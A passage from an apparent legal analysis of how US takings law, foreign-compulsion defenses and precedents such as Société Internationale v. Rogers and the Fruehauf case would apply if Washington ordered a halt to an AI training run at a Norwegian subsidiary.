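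The government would probably win a takings claim if its order only left the machines idle. The gold mine owners in *Central Eureka* lost because officials had closed the mines without taking them over. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead consider how much an owner lost, what it could reasonably have expected, and what kind of action the government took.

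An order that gave the developer's chips to federal agencies would be easier to call a taking, because the government itself would be using the property. Redirecting the capacity this way makes an order look more like a genuine allocation under the Defense Production Act, but it also makes the government more likely to have to pay compensation.

### When the host country orders the opposite

Suppose the parent in California receives an injunction to stop its subsidiary's training run, and Norway forbids the company to comply. The Supreme Court considered a similar conflict in *Société Internationale v. Rogers* (1958). A Swiss company was suing to recover more than $100 million in assets that the US government had seized as German property during the Second World War. The trial judge ordered the company to produce a Swiss bank's records, but the Swiss authorities forbade this under their secrecy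 laws. The company got permission to release about 190,000 documents but not the rest, and the judge dismissed its case.

The Supreme Court reinstated the case because the company had tried in good faith to comply and could not do so without breaking Swiss law. The trial judge could still have ordered the records and drawn unfavorable conclusions from their absence, so the ruling did not excuse the company completely. The justices also distinguished the company from one that had deliberately sought foreign restrictions to avoid producing evidence. An AI developer that quietly asked Norwegian officials to forbid a halt would lose much of its protection under this reasoning.

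A related rule, the foreign compulsion defense, can excuse a company from liability for conduct that another government required in its own territory. In 1970, a federal court in Delaware accepted the defense from oil companies that had refused to sell Venezuelan crude to a refiner because Venezuela had forbidden the sales. The defense usually requires a real command. In *Hartford Fire Insurance Co. v. California* (1993), London insurers argued that British law allowed the conduct Americans were suing them over. The Supreme Court found no conflict between the two countries' laws, because British law did not require that conduct and the insurers could have obeyed both.

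Norway would therefore have to do more than encourage the training run, and even a law against obeying American orders might not be enough. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), executives accused of selling water-treatment chemicals to Cuba cited Canadian and European laws against complying with the US embargo. A federal judge in Pennsylvania rejected the defense because those laws did not force anyone to trade with Cuba. A company ordered to keep the machines at Narvik running would have a stronger case, but only for what it did in Norway. It could still withdraw the engineers and code it supplied from California, unless Norway ordered it to keep supplying them.

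The host country's courts could also take control of the subsidiary away from the parent, as a French court did in 1965. Fruehauf, an American truck-trailer company, owned two-thirds of a French subsidiary that had agreed to make trailers for a customer selling trucks to China. The US Treasury told Fruehauf to stop the sale. The subsidiary's French directors went to court, and the court appointed a temporary administrator to run the company and complete the contract. The Treasury then dropped the matter, accepting that Fruehauf no longer controlled its subsidiary. If a Norwegian court appointed an administrator for the subsidiary at Narvik, an American judge could still forbid the parent to send code or decryption keys, but the administrator could finish the training run if the subsidiary already had them.
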